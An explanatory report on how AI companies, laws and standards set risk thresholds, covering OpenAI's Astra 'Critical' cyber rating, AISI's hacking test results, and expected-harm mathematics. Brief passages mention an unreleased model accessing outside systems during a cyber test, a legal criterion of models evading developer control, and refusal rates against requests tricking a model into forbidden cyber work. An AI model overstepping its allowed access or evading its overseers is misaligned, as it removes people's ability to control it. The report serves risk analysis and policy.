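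SaferAI adapted its criteria from industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. Under these criteria, a company first states the greatest risk it will accept, as a probability and a severity. It then chooses one measure of the risk, such as a test score, and another of the strength of its safeguards. If the risk measure reaches a set level, the safeguard measure must reach a set level too. The company should use a risk model to show that this pair of levels keeps the remaining risk within the limit, and it should pause if it cannot reach the required safeguard level.

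Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. The researchers attributed these low scores to words such as "severe" and "acceptable", which companies often used without any condition that an outsider could measure. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would score 54% overall, but only 39% on analysing and evaluating risk, the lowest of the four areas.

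SaferAI based these percentages on what companies had written down, which may differ from what they do, and checked whether a commitment existed more than how good it was. The benchmark also came from an earlier paper led by Siméon Campos, who also co-wrote the assessment, so a low score partly means that a company has not adopted SaferAI's preferred method. The finding about risk tolerance depends less on SaferAI's judgement, because readers can check for themselves whether a company states a limit.

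SaferAI gives two reasons for wanting that limit in writing. A company that doesn't state one still accepts some level of risk through the safeguards it chooses, but outsiders can't easily examine that level. A written limit also makes it obvious when the company relaxes its standards. Some companies measured risk relative to their competitors. The researchers thought this could weaken standards across the industry. If five companies each add a little risk to what the others have already created, each can report a small increase while the total keeps growing.

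OpenAI has changed several of its practices since the assessment. In May 2026 it published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how it meets new laws in California and the European Union. The company warned that the two frameworks may define catastrophic risk differently, so the same model could pose a "catastrophic" risk under one and not the other. In August, after an unreleased model accessed outside systems during a cyber test, OpenAI paused its largest planned training run of one type and began preparing another version of the Preparedness Framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

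In September, OpenAI issued guidelines in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. OpenAI described full safety cases as a goal and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation. In November, it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that staff from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would independently evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring.

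Outside assessors should make the evidence about models and safeguards more trustworthy. But a safety case is an argument that the risk is below some level, and somebody must choose that level. Until a company sets it in numbers, its safety cases will have the same gap that SaferAI found in the frameworks.

### A "Critical" rating

For example, OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. On 1 September, after more tests, it concluded in *Path to Astra* that Astra was the first model to meet its threshold for critical cyber capabilities. According to OpenAI, Astra can find previously unknown flaws in "many well-protected systems" and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance, if it has suitable tools and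 access.

"Cannot rule out" is a statement about the probability that a model has an ability, not the probability of an attack. Acting on this uncertainty makes sense because a company that waited for proof might release a dangerous model in the meantime. By September, the uncertainty about the ability had mostly gone, but the probability of severe harm was as unclear as before.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, then ran its own test on Zero Energy, its simulation of the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. According to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, the network took five months to build. A security firm helped to build it, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British agency for cyber defence, reviewed the design. Earlier AISI networks contained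 a deliberate weak path for models to find, but this one did not. The models had to gain administrative control of the company's research systems without human help.

| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every attempt | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Succeeded in all 11 runs that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Succeeded in all 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

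AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) notes that in April a model beat the institute's simulation of a small, weakly defended company for the first time. Eight months later, two models reliably beat a much harder simulation. AISI said the results supported OpenAI's view that both models meet the Critical threshold.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs on the same network, Zero Energy, which is good evidence that it can beat that network reliably. A model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed twelve times in a row only about 5% of the time (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05), so Astra's rate on this network is probably higher than that. The runs are much weaker evidence of how many other networks it could beat, which matters because OpenAI's explanation of the rating refers to "many" well-protected systems.

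In a broader test, Irregular, a security company that worked with OpenAI, tested GPT-6 Astra on 226 challenges that use real systems. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of them (38%), compared with 34 (15%) for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra had no success against fully hardened targets. Irregular wrote of "meaningful risk" but gave no number for it.

### What the test leaves open

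AISI switched off the models' safeguards, so its results describe what the models can do, not what a member of the public can get them to do. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists other limits that AISI reported, some of which made the network easier to attack than a well-run company's. The network's machines had automatic protection, but there was no security team and no person or AI to respond to an intrusion. AISI had turned off one standard protection because it did not work well in the simulation. A configuration mistake also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended.

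The lack of a security team may be the most important of these. GPT-6.2 Astra's typical run took more than 15 hours, and GPT-6 Astra's took almost two days. In a real company, somebody might have noticed and stopped the attack, though many companies have nobody watching at night, and a faster model would leave less time to respond.

Other conditions probably made the test harder than many real attacks. The network was small and lacked the old systems that build up in most organizations. No human guided the models, and AISI thought that human guidance, a larger budget or better supporting software could improve the results. Since some conditions made the test easier and others probably made it harder, the 100% success rate is neither an upper nor a lower limit on the success rate against real companies.

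How often someone would try is also unknown. OpenAI's safeguards should reduce the number of serious attempts, and the company has tested them separately. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of test requests designed to trick the model into forbidden cyber work, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

An attacker's chance of success can be much higher or lower than that 8.5%, depending on how many answers they need and how many times they try. If every request had an independent 8.5% chance, somebody who needed one answer and tried five times would have a 36% chance of getting it (1 − 0.915⁵), while somebody who needed five answers in a row would have a chance of about 1 in 225,000 (0.085⁵). Real requests are not independent, because attackers learn from refusals and OpenAI monitors accounts. Researchers would need to know how people misuse the model before they could estimate the number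 of attacks from a refusal rate.

Reports of real attacks provide some of the information the test lacks. Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers were fixing flaws at a record rate in September 2026, but that a similar rise in attacks had not appeared. On 3 November, the head of the NCSC, Richard Horne, warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents over the coming months. Martin (2026) noted in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts had still not seen attackers exploit flaws at a correspondingly higher rate.

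Three weeks later, the NCSC announced "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. But two details in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) make it hard to link the rise to models like Astra. The attackers were mostly combining widely available hacking software with cheap open models or illegally resold access, and the NCSC said none of the weaknesses they exploited were new.

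So the attacks that the NCSC saw did not depend on the ability that made Astra "Critical". They became more frequent because existing methods became faster and cheaper. A capability threshold for finding unknown flaws would not have detected this change. The price of an attack might have given better warning. The $168 in AISI's results may therefore be a better guide to future frequency than the twelve successes, though it covers only the cost of using the model and not an attacker's other costs.

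"A marked rise" is vague because, without a count, nobody can tell whether attacks grew by a tenth or tripled. Some of the increase may also come from criminals who switched to AI tools but would have attacked anyway, in which case total attacks would rise by less.

The cost of an attack is the least certain part. Zero Energy belongs to a fictional company, so taking control of it causes no financial loss. In a real company, the loss would depend on whether the intruder stole research, shut down production or left without doing anything. If an average break-in cost $10 million (an invented figure), 20,000 of them would do $200 billion of damage and reach OpenAI's floor for severe harm. A single attack on an electricity grid or a payment system might do that much damage. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) predicts that AI will increase the speed and scale of attacks more than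 it changes attackers' goals. That suggests many more losses of a familiar size, but faster attackers could also reach more of the targets where one successful attack would be very expensive.

The NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), a response to AISI's test, argues that progress in AI changes the "risk calculus" for every organization. That is reasonable advice, since a company can improve its defences without knowing exactly how much its risk has grown. But an insurer setting a price, or a government comparing cyberattacks with pandemics, would need the missing numbers.

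### Deriving a capability threshold from a risk threshold

Koessler and colleagues propose a way to connect the two kinds of threshold. A company first decides how much risk is acceptable. It then builds a risk model, which traces the paths from the AI system to the harm, and uses it to find the capability at which the risk would exceed that limit. That capability becomes the capability threshold. The company can also use the model to identify safeguards that would bring the risk back down.

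Suppose a company decides that its model may add no more than 1 in 1,000 to the yearly chance of a cyberattack that costs at least $1 billion. It expects 20 groups a year to try to misuse the model against large targets. Its safeguards stop 90% of them, and 1% of successful attacks cost $1 billion or more. If the model raises the attackers' success rate by s, the added yearly chance is roughly:

20 × 0.10 × s × 0.01 = 0.02s

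This stays within 0.001 as long as s is no more than 0.05. The capability threshold is therefore the test score that corresponds to a five-point rise in attackers' success rate. (These inputs are invented, and finding the matching score would be a research project of its own.)

If 200 groups try instead of 20, the added risk becomes 1 in 100, ten times the limit, even though the model is the same and still passes the same test. To return to the limit, the company would have to lower the threshold to half a percentage point or improve its safeguards until they stop 99% of the groups. A company that had picked the five-point threshold directly, without using a risk model to account for likelihood, would have no reason to change anything, even though the risk had grown.

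One argument for working from risk is consistency. A company that applies one limit to both cyberattacks and biological weapons can spend its safety budget where the risk is furthest above the limit. Koessler and colleagues add that setting the limit in advance makes it harder for a company to decide, after seeing the estimate, that the risk was acceptable all along. A risk limit also lets the company change its safeguards as better ones appear, because only the level of risk is fixed.

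Their main objection to risk thresholds is that AI risk is extremely hard to estimate. In the example, experts who disagree by a factor of 100 about the number of attempts, as forecasters of AI catastrophe often do, will also disagree by a factor of 100 about where to put the threshold. A limit on risk also gives companies an incentive to make low estimates. A company that wanted to release a more capable model could assume 2 attempts instead of 20, which would raise the permitted increase in success rate from 5 percentage points to 50.

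Capability thresholds are easier for outsiders to check than risk estimates. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra as Critical, and three months later AISI, a government institute that had run the model on its own test, reported a similar view. If OpenAI had instead announced a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of severe harm, AISI would have had no comparable way to check it. This is a strong argument for testing capabilities, but it doesn't remove the need to estimate risk, because deciding that a capability is dangerous enough to need safeguards involves assumptions about how many people would misuse it and how much damage they would do.

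Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies set risk thresholds, use them to help choose capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions. Risk estimates can also inform a decision directly, but should not be the only basis for it until they are more reliable. The researchers argue that regulators have the most legitimacy to set risk thresholds, because doing so means deciding how to weigh harms against benefits, how much safeguards may cost and how cautious to be when the estimates are uncertain.

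A company could follow most of this advice now by publishing the assumptions behind each capability threshold, including how many attempts it expects and the losses it thinks they would cause. Agencies such as the NCSC could then compare those assumptions with the attacks they see. If the company had assumed 20 serious attempts a year and the agency counted 60, both would know that the threshold was too high, even if they didn't agree on the probability of a catastrophe.

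## How do laws and standards combine probability and severity?

Company thresholds mostly describe the probability of harm in words, and the laws that now cover those companies largely do too. California, New York and Illinois set a minimum severity for "catastrophic risk", in deaths and dollars, but no minimum probability. International standards and EU law define risk using both probability and severity but set no number for either.

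### Standards and EU law

ISO/IEC Guide 51, on safety in product standards, defines risk as the "combination of the probability of occurrence of harm and the ...". ISO 31000, a general standard for organizations, defines it as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". A delayed product launch is a risk under ISO 31000 because it threatens a company's objectives, but under Guide 51 only if it could hurt somebody. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, a review by Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (April 2026), notes that the ISO 31000 definition covers opportunities as well as harm, and therefore gives priority to Guide 51 for frontier AI, meaning the most advanced general-purpose systems.

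The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. It defines risk as a "composite measure" of an event's probability and the magnitude of its consequences, and leaves each organization to decide how much risk to tolerate. Neither "combination" nor "composite measure" requires multiplying probability by severity. A pair of figures or a curve would fit both definitions.

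The EU's AI Act defines risk in almost the same words as Guide 51. It also defines "systemic risk" more narrowly, for the most capable general-purpose models. Such a risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities" and able to spread at scale. It must also have a "significant impact" on the EU market, either because of the model's reach or because of "actual or reasonably foreseeable" harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or society. The Act sets no numerical threshold for "significant", so a harm to rights can qualify even if it causes no deaths and little financial loss.

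### The three American laws

California passed SB 53 in September 2025. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls it the first law of its kind in the United States and notes that the governor had vetoed a stricter bill the year before. The text, which is available in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's frontier model will "materially contribute" to one of two outcomes in a single incident:

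- the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or
- more than $1 billion in damage to property.

The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evaded the control of its developer or user, or carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be a serious crime if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) have the same definition.

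| Text | Severity floor | Probability language | Who makes the estimate | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC Guide 51 | None | "Probability of occurrence of harm" | The organization using it | Voluntary |
| ISO 31000 | None | "Uncertainty" | The organization using it | Voluntary |
| NIST framework | None | An event's "probability of occurring" | The organization using it | Voluntary |
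| AI Act, "risk" | None | "Probability of an occurrence of harm" | The company providing the system or model | In force |
| AI Act, "systemic risk" | "Significant impact", no figure | "Actual or reasonably foreseeable" | The company providing the model | In force |
| California SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion | "Foreseeable and material" | The developer | In force since 1 January 2026 |
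| New York RAISE Act | Same as California | "Foreseeable and material" | The developer | Starts 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same as California | "Foreseeable and material" | The developer | Starts 1 January 2027, with some duties from 2028 |

The EU's rules for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Illinois requires large developers to file a disclosure statement and protect whistleblowers from January 2027, and to publish a safety framework and pay for an audit from January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

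New York's definition changed before it took effect. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the original floor was 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The earlier bill also covered a harm only if it was a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. A harm can be foreseeable without being probable, so the final version probably covers less likely harms as well as smaller ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

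Under the statute, help with a weapon counts only if the resulting incident could also pass the severity floor for casualties or damage. The Future of Privacy Forum's summary lists help with a weapon separately from the 50 casualties, which makes it seem that either is enough.

### How likely is "foreseeable and material"?

None of the three laws defines "foreseeable" or "material", or sets a period over which to judge the probability. One possible reading of "material" comes from American securities law. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), a case about what companies must tell investors, the US Supreme Court weighed an uncertain event's probability against its magnitude to decide whether it was material. If a court applied that test to AI, the risk of a disaster that could kill a million people would be material at a much lower probability than the risk of one that could kill 60. The definition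 would then account for severity twice, in its minimum level of harm and in the word "material".

For now, a company with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that trains a frontier model must set its own thresholds for capabilities that "could pose a catastrophic risk". It must also publish summaries of its risk assessments when it releases a model, but the summaries don't have to include a probability.

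All three states prohibit "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. This rule is easier to apply to numbers than to words. If a company published a probability of 1 in 10,000 while its staff had estimated 1 in 100, investigators could compare the figures, but it would be harder to show that the company had misled anyone if it wrote only that the risk was "low".

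Illinois also requires a yearly independent audit from 2028. The auditor reports on whether the company complied with the law and on its internal controls. An auditor could therefore confirm that a company assessed a risk as promised without judging whether the estimate was any good.

### A harm just below the floor

Suppose a developer's model could carry out two cyberattacks without human oversight, with these invented probabilities and losses:

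| Target | Yearly probability | Damage | Expected yearly damage | Above the $1 billion floor? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Port | 30% | $900 million | $270 million | No |
| Payment network | 1 in 10,000 | $2 billion | $200,000 | Yes |

The port attack has 1,350 times the expected damage of the attack on the payment network, but it doesn't meet the definition of catastrophic risk. The payment network attack does, if a probability of 1 in 10,000 counts as "foreseeable and material".

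This example assumes that each attack does a fixed amount of damage, which makes the floor look worse than it is. If damage from the port attack instead followed an exponential distribution with a mean of $900 million, about a third of such attacks would cost more than $1 billion (e^(−1.11) ≈ 0.33). The yearly chance of passing the floor would then be about 10%, which the developer could hardly call immaterial. So when a harm just below the floor is likely, a harm above it is often fairly likely too.

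The floor leaves a bigger gap for harms that accumulate over many incidents. The casualties must come from a single incident, so 100 incidents that each killed 40 people would cause 4,000 deaths, but none of the incidents would qualify. System A, which causes 10 deaths every year, would fall outside the definition unless it also injured many more people, while System C might fall within it.

The two parts of the states' floor are fairly consistent with each other. A billion dollars for 50 people is $20 million each, about twice the $10 million value of a statistical life. The floors in the expert surveys implied $100,000 per death in one case and $2 billion in the other. The states' floor is far below the one in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, so a model could pose a catastrophic risk under California's definition without coming near OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

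### Why fix severity and leave probability vague?

The findings that lawmakers in California and New York published with their laws explain the general approach, but not why the laws put a number on severity and not on probability. Legislators in both states found that some developers were publishing too little for the public to judge the risks. The governor of California had convened a working group that recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, and AI Safety Newsletter's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature* describes SB 53 as an attempt to put that advice into law.

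If the aim is to gather information, a floor in deaths and dollars has a practical advantage, because people can check whether an incident met it. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois. Investigators can count casualties, but they can't tell from one disaster whether its probability had been 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000. When California's Department of Technology recommends changes to which models and companies SB 53 covers, it must consider whether outsiders can verify who is covered. That instruction doesn't apply to the harm floor, so it is only indirect evidence that legislators chose the floor because it can be checked.

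This advantage mostly disappears before release. A developer deciding whether an attack could do more than $1 billion of damage has to forecast the damage, which may be as uncertain as the probability.

The other likely reason is a lack of data. Koessler and colleagues made the same point about company risk thresholds. The European Commission acknowledges the problem in the *Safety & Security Chapter* of its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which appeals to the precautionary principle for risks where scientific data do "not yet permit a complete assessment". A statutory limit of, say, 1 in 1,000 a year would have forced companies to produce figures that nobody could defend.

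Incident reporting might eventually supply some of the missing data. From January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed. Those summaries should help people estimate how often smaller accidents happen, but they will contain little about disasters that have never happened.

### What the EU's regulator receives

The Code is voluntary, and companies can show in other ways that they comply with the AI Act. A company that signs it agrees to "estimate the probability and severity of harm" for each systemic risk. It can express the result as a risk score, a risk matrix, a probability distribution or another suitable format, in words or numbers. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, could receive any of the following for the same cyber risk (the figures are invented):

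| Format | What the company reports | What the AI Office learns | What it can't tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score in words | "Moderate" | The company's overall judgement | Whether the harm is unlikely or mild |
| Matrix in words | "Unlikely" and "high impact" | That the harm would be serious but the company doesn't expect it | What either term means in numbers |
| Matrix in numbers | 5–10% chance of €100 million to €1 billion in damage | Expected damage of €5 million to €100 million from this scenario | The chance of damage above €1 billion |
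| Probability distribution | 7% above €100 million, 1% above €1 billion, 0.1% above €10 billion, and so on | The chance of passing any floor | Whether the figures are accurate |

The numerical matrix can leave out most of the risk, despite looking precise. A 0.1% chance of €100 billion in damage would add €100 million to the expected damage, at least doubling it, but the cell leaves this out. The Code's examples of these formats also lack a time period, so "5–10%" could refer to one year or to the life of the model.

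Of these formats, only a distribution lets the AI Office apply its own floor. But a distribution is only as reliable as the evidence behind it, and a company with little data might do better to report a wide range than a smooth curve. Ziosi and colleagues warn that numerical scores can hide uncertainty and look more precise than they are. They also find that companies have little specific guidance on how to present an estimate that covers many interacting scenarios.

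The Code partly makes up for this by requiring companies to give the AI Office their assumptions, risk modelling results and test results, and a comparison of the risk with and without safeguards. The Office's staff could use these to question a "moderate" rating or try to make their own estimate. Companies must also use "at least state-of-the-art" estimation methods, which seems inconsistent with letting them answer in one word. The AI Office could rely on that requirement to ask for more as methods improve.

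### Deciding what is acceptable

After estimating a risk, a company that follows the Code must decide whether the risk is acceptable, using criteria it wrote down in advance. These criteria are usually tiers that the company defines "in terms of model capabilities". Adding risk estimates to a tier is optional. A company could therefore estimate the probability and severity of a cyberattack and then base its decision mainly on a test score, as long as it takes the estimate into account and justifies the result.

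Ziosi and colleagues make much the same criticism as Koessler and colleagues, that this reliance on capabilities leaves out much of what makes harm likely. They add that it is hard to work out how strong the safeguards should be without a concrete scenario of harm. Capability tests are a particularly poor guide to risks such as discrimination, which a model's performance may not reveal.

The Code also requires a safety margin, to allow for improvements in the model after testing, tests that miss some of its abilities, and safeguards that fail. Suppose a company's tier begins at a score of 60% on a hacking test. If new tools might add 5 points after release and earlier tests had missed up to 8 points, the company should treat a score of 47% as reaching the tier. The Code sets no minimum size for the margin and requires only that it be "appropriate". Ziosi and colleagues found that developers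 often had no margin. They also contrast AI with aviation, where a government agency sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents.

Finally, the company must show that each risk is acceptable and that its "overall systemic risk" is too. According to Ziosi and colleagues, developers' frameworks rarely explain how to do this, and experts have not settled whether one unacceptable risk should make the whole model unacceptable. If the AI Office had a probability for each risk, all for the same floor and period, it could at least estimate the chance that one or more of the harms occurs, which it could not do from a set of "moderate" ratings.

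## What is gained and lost by multiplying probability by severity?

The AI Office could compare a company's risks more easily if each came as a single number. The usual candidate is expected harm, which is calculated by multiplying each possible loss by its probability and adding the results. This works well for harms common enough to average out, but for rare disasters the result can depend almost entirely on the parts of the estimate people know least about.

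### One unit for unlike risks

Suppose, using invented figures, that AI-assisted phone scams cost victims $5,000 each and happen 100,000 times a year. An AI-assisted attack on the power grid would cost $20 billion and has a 1% chance of happening each year. The expected yearly loss is $500 million from the scams and $200 million from the grid attack. With $10 million, a government could either cut the scams by 5%, preventing $25 million of expected losses a year, or halve the chance of the grid attack, preventing $100 million. A government that cared about expected losses should protect the grid, even though the scams cause more of them.

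The same unit works across industries. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* argues that numerical estimates let people compare AI risks with better-studied risks in other sectors and make it easier to see where assessors disagree. If one expert calls the grid risk "high" and another calls it "moderate", they might find that they agree about how severe the damage would be and disagree only about its probability.

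Expected harms can also be added without knowing how the risks are linked, unlike the 24 probabilities of catastrophe in the Delphi study. The scams and the grid attack together have an expected loss of $700 million a year, even if both become more likely whenever a more capable model comes out. The sum is wrong only if somebody counts the same loss twice.

Another argument for using averages is that actual results approach them in the long run. If a country had 1,000 independent copies of system B, each with a 1% yearly chance of killing 1,000 people, it could expect about 10 accidents and 10,000 deaths a year, and most years would be fairly close to that. With 1,000 copies of system C, the expected toll would also be 10,000 deaths a year, but nobody would die in 999 years out of 1,000, and 10 million people would die in the remaining year.

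The philosopher Bradley Monton uses this kind of gap to argue against maximizing expected value, since a person makes too few decisions in one life for good and bad luck to even out. Wilkinson's *In defense of fanaticism* (2020) replies that the argument is weaker in ethics, because how well the world goes depends on countless decisions by many people, whose luck can even out. That reply suits road safety better than human extinction, which would leave nobody to make further decisions.

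### Deaths and dollars are not utility

Expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice, gives a reason to multiply that doesn't depend on the long run. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that anyone whose preferences meet a few consistency conditions chooses as if maximizing a probability-weighted average. One condition is that someone who prefers A to B, and B to C, also prefers A to C. Another is that someone who prefers A to B still prefers A when a coin toss decides whether they get their choice or a third option.

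The average in the theorem is an average of utility, a number for how good or bad the person considers each outcome. Utility need not be proportional to deaths or dollars. A company worth $1 billion would much rather lose $10 million for certain than face a 1% chance of losing everything, even though the expected loss is $10 million either way. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) give the example of someone who prefers saving 10 people for certain to tossing a coin between saving 9 and saving 11. Expected utility theory permits that preference, but a rule of maximizing the expected number of lives saved does not.

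Systems A, B and C all have an expected harm of 10 deaths a year. Their order depends on how badness grows with the death toll:

| How bad a disaster is | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to deaths | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Deaths to the power 1.2 | 16 | 40 | 251 |
| Square root of deaths | 3.2 | 0.32 | 0.0032 |

In the second row, twice as many deaths is about 2.3 times as bad. Someone might choose this weighting because a very large disaster also destroys the hospitals and governments that would help people recover. It makes System C the worst by far. In the third row, each extra death matters less than the one before, and System C looks almost harmless. All three rows are consistent with expected utility theory, so the theory supports multiplying probability by severity but doesn't show that severity should be measured by the number of deaths.

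*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* assesses whether companies state the risk they will tolerate "as a product of severity (quantitative) and probability (quantitative)". If a company published only the product, say 10 deaths a year, A, B and C would be equally acceptable. The paper also assesses whether companies describe scenarios and give a probability for each, which would show how A, B and C differ.

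### Separate does not mean independent

People who keep probability and severity apart can still make a mistake when they put them back together. Suppose a panel considers two views of an AI system equally credible:

| View | Chance of an accident | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | 1% | 100 | 1 |
| Pessimistic | 20% | 1,000,000 | 200,000 |
| Average of the two | 10.5% | 500,050 | about 100,000 |

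The expected harm is about 100,000 deaths, the average of the last column. But someone given only the average probability and the average severity would multiply 10.5% by 500,050 and get about 52,500 deaths, little more than half the right answer.

The error comes from giving both death tolls equal weight. The two views are equally credible before an accident, but an accident is 20 times as likely if the pessimistic view is true. If one happens, the pessimistic view is probably right, so the expected toll is about 952,000, not 500,050. Multiplying 10.5% by 952,000 gives the correct 100,000.

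The error can also go the other way. If the views were instead a 20% chance of 100 deaths and a 1% chance of a million, the correct figure would be about 5,000. The two averages would be the same as before, and multiplying them would still give 52,500, now more than ten times too high. In general:

expected harm = average probability × average severity + covariance

The covariance measures how much probability and severity rise and fall together across the views. It is positive in the first case, negative in the second, and zero if they are unrelated.

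Estimates of probability and severity seem likely to be positively correlated for many AI risks, because someone who expects AI systems to become very capable will often expect accidents to be both more common and more severe. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, lists correlated inputs among the common faults in risk scoring and notes that analysts can test for them statistically if they have numbers. Survey organizers can avoid the problem by multiplying each expert's own figures before averaging, but nobody can correct it later from a report that gives only the two averages.

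### When the average loss is far from typical

Even for one analyst with one view, the average can be a strange summary of a heavy-tailed risk. A common model for such losses is the Pareto distribution. If m is the smallest possible loss, the probability that a loss X exceeds some size x is:

P(X > x) = (m/x)^a, for x of at least m

The tail index, a, sets how quickly large losses become rare. At a = 1.1, a loss ten times as large is about 13 times less likely. The median loss is then about 1.9m and the mean is 11m, where m is the smallest loss. If the smallest accident kills 1,000 people, half of all accidents kill fewer than about 1,900, but the average toll is 11,000, and about 93% of accidents kill fewer people than that.

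An assessor who asked experts to describe a typical accident would therefore get an answer almost six times too low for calculating expected harm. Past accidents are also an unreliable guide, because the worst 1% of accidents account for about two-thirds of the expected harm, and a record of 100 accidents has a 37% chance of containing none of them (0.99¹⁰⁰).

The mean is also extremely sensitive to the tail index:

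| Tail index a | Median loss | Chance of a loss above 100m | Mean loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4m | 0.01% | 2m |
| 1.5 | 1.6m | 0.1% | 3m |
| 1.1 | 1.9m | 0.6% | 11m |
| 1.01 | 2.0m | 0.95% | 101m |
| 1 | 2.0m | 1% | Infinite |

When a falls from 1.1 to 1.01, the median and the chance of a very large loss hardly change, but the mean rises ninefold. Analysts would need data on an enormous number of accidents to tell the two distributions apart.

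When a = 1, the mean is infinite. We can see why by dividing the losses into bands from m to 2m, 2m to 4m, 4m to 8m and so on. Each band is half as likely as the one before, but its losses are twice as large, so every band adds the same amount to the mean (about 0.69m). There are infinitely many bands, so the total grows without limit. If a is below 1, each band adds more than the one before.

An infinite expected harm is useless for comparing policies, because a safeguard that halves the chance of an accident leaves the expected harm infinite. *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) discusses the same difficulty in the St Petersburg gamble, a coin-tossing game with an infinite expected prize. Standard theory gives a one-half chance of playing the game the same value as playing it for certain. The paper proposes using infinite numbers of different sizes, so that a one-half chance of playing has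 half the value.

A death toll can't exceed the number of people alive, about 8 billion. With m = 1,000 and any larger toll counted as 8 billion, the mean is only about 17,000 at a = 1 but about 5.7 million at a = 0.5. In the second case, it would double if the cap were four times as high. So a cap makes the mean finite, but for the heaviest tails the mean depends mostly on the cap.

### Weitzman's dismal theorem

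An analyst's uncertainty about a model can be enough to produce a heavy tail. Suppose the death toll in an accident follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 1,000. The chance that an accident kills more than 10,000 people is then 0.0045%. If the analyst is 90% sure of that mean but thinks there is a 10% chance that it is 10,000, the chance rises to 3.7%, about 800 times as high. Nearly all of that 3.7% comes from the possibility that the mean is 10,000.

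Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, built a general argument on this effect. Economists do not know the scale of the damage warming might do, and they have limited data to estimate it. When they average over the possible scales, the combined distribution has a fatter tail than any of the distributions averaged. Under the common assumption that well-being falls without limit as consumption approaches zero, this fat tail makes the expected loss infinite, a result Weitzman called the dismal theorem. Cost-benefit analysis then breaks down, because any finite cost looks worth paying.

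Weitzman (2011) later emphasized the basic idea more than the theorem, and compared how fast probabilities fall in the tail with how fast damages rise. If damages rise faster, the worst cases dominate the total expected harm.

One of the main replies came from the economist William Nordhaus. In *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, Nordhaus (2009) agreed that Weitzman had made an important point about choosing probability distributions, but argued that the theorem needs conditions that do not hold in a wide range of cases. One of the most doubtful is its assumption about well-being, which puts no limit on how bad ruin can be. Someone who accepted this would give up almost everything to reduce a tiny chance of ruin, yet people accept a small risk of death whenever they drive to the shops. Chicago Policy Review's *Once In A Centillion Years* adds that, for Nordhaus, the right amount to spend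 also depends on whether society can use new knowledge to prevent the disaster. People who can foresee a disaster and change course are less exposed to the most extreme outcomes.

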